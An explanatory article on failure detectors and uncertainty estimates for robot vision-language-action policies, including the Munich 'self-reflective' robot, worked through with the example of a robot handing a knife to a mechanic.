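W′ = W + (σ/√d) · ABᵀ

where A and B are narrow matrices of random numbers, d is the number of inputs to W, and σ sets the strength of the change. The original model and four altered versions each compute a chunk from the same images and the same starting noise. The failure score is the variance between their movements, averaged over five successive chunks. The robot executes only the original model's chunk.

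The researchers ran π0.5 6,000 times in LIBERO-PRO's changed scenes. The table compares the methods by ROC-AUC.

| Method | Changed scenes in simulation | Real arm, new cup colour |
|---|---|---|
| Altered weights | 87% | 86% |
| Action entropy | 84% | 72% |
| Variance between sampled actions | 81% | 80% |
| Random network distillation | 74% | 95% |

In simulation, altering the weights gave the best average, but the results ranged from 64% to 96% depending on the tasks and the change. On average, this method raised an alarm 56% of the way through an attempt. On the real arm, π0.5 had learned to put a green cup in a box, and the researchers tested it with a black one. Random network distillation did best there, perhaps because in such a simple setting almost anything unfamiliar makes the robot fail. The test included only 20 failures and 30 successes, so the ranking could easily change.

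The method also relies on some recorded failures to set σ. A σ of 0.6 worked best for π0.5 in simulation, but on the real arm even 0.3 gave a ROC-AUC of 40%, worse than guessing. Lee and Har chose 0.1 after comparing values on 30 attempts, ten of which had failed. A developer using the method for knife handovers would probably need to record some failures with a blunt knife to find the right σ.

Running extra versions of the model also takes time, although the researchers don't report how much. If each version took 77 milliseconds, as π0.5 did on the computer used for VLA-FAIL, running five in succession would take about 0.4 seconds.

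### Warning before the first movement

Some of these scores are available before the robot picks up the knife, while others need it to have moved.

| Signal | Earliest possible alarm |
|---|---|
| Random network distillation, Mahalanobis distance | After the first image, before any movement |
| Action entropy, altered weights | After the policy computes its first chunk, before the robot executes it |
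| STAC, ACC | At the second chunk, after the robot has executed part of the first |
| Sentinel's vision-language model | After a stretch of video and several seconds of computing |

An early alarm is useful only if it distinguishes failures from successes. In FIPER's tests with the T-shaped object, random network distillation alone raised alarms after 2% of the allowed time, but its balanced accuracy was 55%, little better than chance.

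VLA-Scope deals with this in two stages. In the first, the classifier detects changed scenes at the start of an attempt, and another classifier identifies what has changed and was right in 91% of changed scenes. The second stage estimates the risk of failure from the type of change, the movements so far and the model's internal features. Unlike the other detectors in this section, VLA-Scope learns from recorded failures.

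Zhu and colleagues found that OpenVLA failed in 77.5% of attempts when the camera had moved, but in only 27.5% when the layout of objects had changed. A robot could therefore refuse to start after a camera change, and proceed, but more cautiously than usual, after a layout change.

The risk estimate starts after ten movements, when its ROC-AUC is only 69%. It also runs only if the first stage classifies the scene as unfamiliar. Of the 216 changed scenes that the first stage failed to flag, 45 ended in failure without a risk estimate. When a robot hands over a knife, it would be better to estimate the risk in every scene, since the scoring itself takes less than a millisecond.

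A handover robot would also have to keep checking during the approach, in case the knife slips.

### Half a metre from the hand

Suppose the gripper is 0.5 m from a stationary hand and approaching at 0.25 m/s, so it will arrive in 2 seconds. If something goes wrong just after the robot has taken its pictures, the detector cannot register it until the next chunk. The robot computes a new chunk every 0.8 seconds, as in the chair task, and takes 0.08 seconds to compute the chunk and the failure score. The arm then takes 0.3 seconds to stop, which is an invented figure.

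| | Alarm at the next chunk | Alarm one chunk later | Alarm two chunks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time before the gripper arrives | 2.00 s | 2.00 s | 2.00 s |
| Waiting for the next chunk | 0.80 s | 0.80 s | 0.80 s |
| Waiting for further chunks | 0 s | 0.80 s | 1.60 s |
| Computing | 0.08 s | 0.08 s | 0.08 s |
| Stopping | 0.30 s | 0.30 s | 0.30 s |
| Time left | 0.82 s | 0.02 s | −0.78 s |
| Distance left | 20 cm | 0.5 cm | None |

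The calculation is slightly pessimistic because it treats the arm as moving at full speed until it stops. But it measures distance from the gripper, and a tool that sticks out 15 cm in front would use up most of the 20 cm. The person may also reach forward. If their hand approaches at 0.5 m/s, it meets the robot after 0.67 seconds, before even the earliest alarm.

The Mahalanobis distance fits the first column best because VLA-FAIL does not average it over time. ACC reacts more slowly because each new reading counts for only 10% of the smoothed score. If the disagreement between chunks jumps from zero to twice the alarm threshold and stays there, the smoothed score takes seven chunks to cross the threshold, or 5.6 seconds at 0.8 seconds per chunk. Sentinel's vision-language model would be even slower, and the gripper would move 3.5 m during the model's average response time.

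Computing new chunks more often, say every 0.2 seconds, would help, because an alarm at the next chunk would then leave 1.42 seconds, or about 35 cm of travel. VLA-FAIL is fast enough for this, though the arm may move less smoothly. The robot could also pause half a metre from the hand and continue only after several low readings. This would add a second or two but give the slower scores time to rise if something had already gone wrong.

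### Harmless surprises and familiar-looking failures

In one of Sentinel's simulated tests, two robots had to close a box of an unfamiliar size. Detectors that compared images with earlier ones flagged every successful attempt as a failure, while STAC flagged about 7% of them.

FIPER raises an alarm only when the robot's actions are scattered and the scene is unfamiliar, because many new scenes are harmless. On average, its scores for both were higher in failed attempts in familiar scenes than in successful attempts in unfamiliar ones, which supports the design. But the scores of individual failures and successes overlapped, as the false alarms in 35% of successful attempts show.

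Missing a failure is the more dangerous error in a handover. Seligmann and colleagues warn that VLA-FAIL can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction, because its features look normal and its successive plans agree. If the mechanic asked for a screwdriver and the robot smoothly brought the open knife it usually brings, both scores might stay low. Altering the model's weights might not help either if every version had learned the same habit. The researchers say nobody should rely on their detector alone for safety around people.

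None of these five detectors was tested with a person receiving an object. If the mechanic moves their hand to the left, a good policy changes its plan, so successive chunks disagree even though nothing is wrong. ACC and STAC may then raise false alarms. Raising the threshold to avoid these would make the detectors miss more real failures.

Another problem is that a robot holding out a knife should often stay still until the person is ready, whereas standing still was never the right thing to do in VLA-FAIL's real-world tests. ACC divides by the planned range of movement, so when the arm is nearly still, even small errors in the plan can produce a high score. VLA-FAIL sets a minimum for this range because smaller values amplified the noise from a stationary robot. Developers would have to choose this minimum again for handovers, using recordings of people who hesitate, reach early or move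 their hand at the last moment.

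## The Munich robot that stops and waits for help

A failure detector only raises an alarm, so something else has to determine what the robot does next. Technische Universität München's *“Self-reflective” robot recognizes its limitations* (2026) describes a system in which the robot stops and a person shows it what to do. The university announced the system on 23 November 2026. Angela Schoellig and Ralf Römer, the first author of the FIPER study, lead the research.

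The robot runs a VLA built on a fairly small language model, such as Google's PaliGemma, so it can react quickly. The system assesses whether the robot can do its current task. If the robot stops, a researcher guides it through the unfamiliar movement, which produces a new recording. Training then stores the new skill in an adapter, a small add-on to the network, so that older skills stay intact. Two of the group's 2026 papers match this description, one on measuring uncertainty and one on adapters.

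### Measuring uncertainty with two copies of a policy

Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, fine-tune at least two copies of a VLA on the same recordings, shuffled differently. The method works for policies that use flow matching, such as π0.5. At each step, both copies compute a direction v from the same images and the same unfinished movement. The score, called velocity-field disagreement (VFD), is

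VFD = (1/N) Σ κ(τ) ‖v₁(a, τ, o, l) − v₂(a, τ, o, l)‖², with κ(τ) = τ/(1 − τ)

where N is the number of steps and τ again rises from 0 to 1 as the noise becomes a movement. The software averages this over several sets of starting noise and lets each copy take a turn at producing the movement. The weight κ is 0.11 at τ = 0.1 but 9 at τ = 0.9, so disagreement counts most when the movement is nearly complete.

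If the demonstrators solved a task in two different ways, both copies should learn the two ways in the same proportions, so VFD stays low even though the sampled movements vary. The copies are more likely to differ in a scene that the recordings barely cover. But they come from the same pre-trained model and the same recordings, so they can make the same mistake.

Römer and colleagues report that VFD detected failures with overall accuracy 8 percentage points higher than existing methods. They also use VFD in a procedure called SAVE to choose which new demonstrations to collect. SAVE prioritises tasks with high average VFD and selects the most uncertain starting scene for the demonstration. On three real tasks, this raised the final success rate from 39% to 47% with the same number of demonstrations.

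SAVE chooses the scenes before the robot moves, whereas the announced robot stops and gets help on the spot. *RECALL* (2026) is closer to the announced robot. It chooses when to collect new demonstrations by predicting when a VLA needs help.

### Whether the method saves a fifth of the training

Römer says the method reduces the training required by up to 20%, and the German announcement, *Durch neues KI-Modell* (2026), gives the same figure. The figure probably comes from simulations. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues reported in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Vision-Language-Action Models*, an earlier version of the VFD paper, that SAVE needed at least 22% fewer demonstrations than the alternatives.

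Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), at Leipzig University's centre for computer-assisted surgery, repeated the experiment in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*. They used a small VLA and ten long LIBERO tasks, three of which it had already learned. They used each method to request five demonstrations in each of 15 rounds. The table shows success rates averaged over three repetitions. GU is another measure of disagreement between two policies.

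| Choice of demonstrations | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 15 rounds | New demonstrations among the 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 43.0% | 50.9% | 54.7% | 46 |
| VFD | 47.6% | 56.7% | 61.9% | 69 |
| GU | 49.6% | 59.0% | 64.4% | 63 |

VFD beat random choice but fell short of the 67.1% in the original study. If its success rate rose evenly between measurements, VFD reached 54.7% after about 45 requests, 40% fewer than the 75 that random choice needed. But random choice often requested demonstrations that the policy already had. VFD needed roughly 41 new demonstrations and random choice 46, a difference of about a tenth. GU did slightly better than VFD, which had beaten every alternative in the original study.

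The Munich claim is therefore plausible for the time people spend giving demonstrations, but not for computing time. Training the policy took about 37 minutes per round, and VFD added 44 minutes, most of it for training the second copy.

Keller and colleagues propose a cheaper score that needs only one policy. It measures how well the training scenes cover the current one. With a single stored scene, the score would be

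u = 1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²)/(1 + λ)

where d is the distance between the two scenes in the model's internal features, ℓ sets how quickly similarity fades, and λ is a small constant, here 0.001. The score is almost 0 for an identical scene, 0.63 at a distance of ℓ and 0.98 at 2ℓ. One version of this method reached 65.7% success and added only about a minute per round.

### New tasks and bad attempts

The Leipzig results also show a weakness that matters for handovers. VFD's ranking of tasks correlated well (0.75) with how often the policy succeeded at them, but counting the demonstrations for each task gave a higher correlation, 0.82. Within a task, VFD's ROC-AUC for failures was only 55%, little better than guessing.

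So VFD might stop a robot that has never handed over a knife, but it would hardly help one that has learned to do so and is about to fail. The researchers calculated these scores from the starting scene, and after ten rounds, 44% of the variation in results was between repeated runs of the same scene, which no score based on that scene could predict. Checking again during the movement might help, but VFD took about 4.7 seconds per scene in Leipzig's tests, and in that time a gripper moving at 0.25 m/s would travel more than a metre.

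VFD also reacts to harmless changes, scoring a strongly reworded instruction higher than an original one in 95% of comparisons. If the mechanic asked for "the cutter" instead of "the knife", the robot might stop even though it could do the job.

### Adding a skill without losing others

Training a robot on a new task normally changes its whole neural network, so the robot can lose skills it already had. This is called catastrophic forgetting. For example, a robot that learned to hand over a new wrench might start letting go of knives too early.

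Römer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE*, avoid this by leaving the original network unchanged and adding adapters beside some of its layers:

output = M(x) + W₂ · ReLU(W₁x)

Here x is the layer's input and M(x) is its original output. The matrix W₁ condenses x into a shorter list, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and W₂ expands the list again. Training on a new task changes only the new adapters, which enlarge the model by about 2% per task.

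The robot then has to choose an adapter without being told which task it is doing. For each task, CLARE trains small networks called autoencoders, which compress a layer's input and then reconstruct it. An autoencoder is most accurate on inputs like those it was trained on, so CLARE activates the adapter whose autoencoder makes the smallest error.

The researchers taught a real robot arm five tasks in sequence. After each new task, they tested every task learned so far ten times. The table compares CLARE with experience replay, which mixes old recordings into the training for each new task.

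| Task | Replay, when learned | Replay, at the end | CLARE, when learned | CLARE, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bowl on a plate | 100% | 60% | 100% | 90% |
| Stack a bowl on three others | 70% | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| Put a moka pot on a stove | 20% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Close a drawer | 80% | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Put a block in a drawer and close it | 30% | 30% | 50% | 50% |

At the end, CLARE succeeded in 32 of 50 attempts and replay in 20. Retraining the whole network for each task worked slightly better on new tasks, but success on earlier tasks fell by 80 percentage points on average. These results are good evidence that adapters reduce forgetting, but the remembered skills were often unreliable. The moka pot, which hangs at an angle when the robot lifts it by the handle, reached the stove in only three of the last ten attempts.

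The university says learning a new skill within the same model is new, but other groups had already done this with adapters. CLARE's narrower contribution is to select adapters without task labels or stored recordings. It always selects one, even if every autoencoder makes a large error. Such errors could serve as a warning, but CLARE doesn't use them to stop the robot. SAVE instead prevents forgetting by replaying old recordings. The two papers therefore support self-assessment and adapters separately, which is weaker evidence for a robot that combines them.

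Learning a real task also took about five hours of training, so showing the robot the task would not get the mechanic a knife any sooner. Developers would have to repeat their handover tests each time the robot learns a new skill, because a new autoencoder might take over scenes that an older one used to handle.

### Asking about the request and the object

Robots asked for help before VLAs became common. Ren and colleagues presented KnowNo at the Conference on Robot Learning in 2023. In KnowNo, a language model assigns probabilities to several possible next steps. Conformal prediction sets a threshold for removing unlikely steps, so that the correct one remains in at least a chosen share of cases. The robot carries out the step if only one remains and asks a person if several do.

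Suppose the mechanic asks for "the knife", and the model assigns a probability of 48% to the closed knife, 40% to the open one and 12% to a screwdriver. With a threshold of 30%, both knives remain options, so the robot asks which one to bring. This would prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but KnowNo's probabilities don't measure whether the arm can carry out the plan.

The robot may also be wrong about what it sees. The MIT News article *How Do You Teach a Robot It Might Be Wrong?* summarises UQ-DAAAM, a 2026 system from MIT that compares descriptions of an object from different viewpoints. A utility knife may look closed from above, while a side view shows the blade. If the descriptions disagree, the robot should look again before picking the knife up. If bad lighting hides the blade from every side, the descriptions may agree and still be wrong.

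### What false alarms cost

Self-assessment covers dangers that a safety filter does not, and developers can also use it to find which demonstrations are missing. Schoellig adds that people who work with such robots become more confident in their safety, but this probably depends on how often the robot stops for no good reason.

If 20 of 1,000 handovers would fail, a detector that catches 90% of failures but also flags 5% of good attempts would catch 18 failures, miss 2 and raise 49 false alarms. The next table varies these illustrative figures. Its third row uses the detection and false-alarm rates from FIPER's tests.

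| Failures per 1,000 | Failures caught | Good attempts flagged | Missed failures | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 5% | 2 | 49 | 27% |
| 20 | 90% | 1% | 2 | 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 91% | 35% | 2 | 343 | 5% |
| 2 | 90% | 5% | 0.2 | 50 | 3% |

In the first row, the robot makes fewer than three needless stops for each failure it prevents, which is well worth it when the tool is an open knife. If the robot becomes ten times more reliable and the detector stays the same, as in the last row, nearly every alarm is false, and people have even less reason to take the next one seriously.

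Experiments suggest that people notice this. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave students a task during which alarms sounded, and 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were genuine, depending on the group. About nine in ten participants responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be genuine. If people followed that pattern here, they would act on only about a quarter of the alarms in the first row.

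The Munich robot stops by itself, but a person who has seen many needless stops may restart it without looking, pull the knife out of its gripper or switch the detector off.

Frequent false alarms do not always have this effect. Wickens and colleagues (2009) studied 495 warnings of possible aircraft conflicts, 45% of them false. They found no evidence that air traffic controllers ignored more genuine warnings at centres with more false ones. But controllers can follow the aircraft on their own screens, and often acted before the warning came. The mechanic under the car cannot see the arm well enough to judge an alarm, so a colleague with a clear view should decide whether the robot may continue.

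### When the blade is already at someone's fingers

An alarm also helps only if the response is safer than carrying on. If the response went wrong one time in 20, the 67 alarms in the first row would lead to about three new failures.

Stopping is usually safe while the gripper is not yet near the hand. But if the blade has trapped the mechanic's finger against the underside of the car, an arm that locks its joints keeps the finger trapped, and the mechanic may not be able to push the arm away. Pulling the finger out would drag it along the blade's edge. The arm should stop driving forward and yield when someone pushes it, while still supporting the knife's weight.

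Withdrawing, by contrast, works well if nobody is touching the knife and the way back is clear. But if a finger rests on the edge, an arm retreating at 0.25 m/s draws 5 cm of blade across the finger in 0.2 seconds, about as long as a person needs to react.

A tighter grip by the robot can stop a knife from slipping before the person has taken its weight. Once the person is holding it, the tighter grip makes them pull harder, which worsens the jerk when the robot lets go late.

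| Response | When it works best | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The blade has not reached the hand | A trapped hand stays trapped |
| Withdraw | Nobody is touching the knife | The edge slides across a finger |
| Tighten the grip | The knife is slipping and the person is not yet holding it | The knife jerks free when the person pulls |
| Put the knife on a table | The robot has not yet approached the person | Someone else may pick it up |

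The robot therefore needs to detect contact before it chooses a response. While the robot and the person are both holding the knife, the robot should probably keep its arm still without pushing, and keep its grip until force readings show that the person either has a firm hold or has let go. It can release the knife in the first case and back away in the second. A separate, simple program should control this, because the alarm means the policy may be unreliable. A humanoid would also have to keep its balance, and PRISM is meant to predict whether it can.

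### Handing over by way of a table

If the alarm comes early enough, the robot can switch to an indirect handover by putting the knife on a table. The robot and the person then never hold the knife at the same time, so neither has to judge when the other has a firm grip. A fixed holder could cover the blade and present the handle, and the arm could use a path that engineers have checked in advance.

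This also means that false alarms waste little time. If each detour to the table took an extra 15 seconds, the 49 false alarms in the first example would add about 12 minutes per 1,000 handovers. A garage could go further and use the table for every open knife, keeping direct handovers for tools that cannot cut anyone.

The mechanic under the car would need a holder on the floor within reach. A robot arm working that close could hit the mechanic, so the holder could be a drawer that passes through a screen. The robot would load it from one side, and the mechanic's side would open only after the arm had withdrawn. The drawer would also need a lock if children or others who should not have a knife could reach it.
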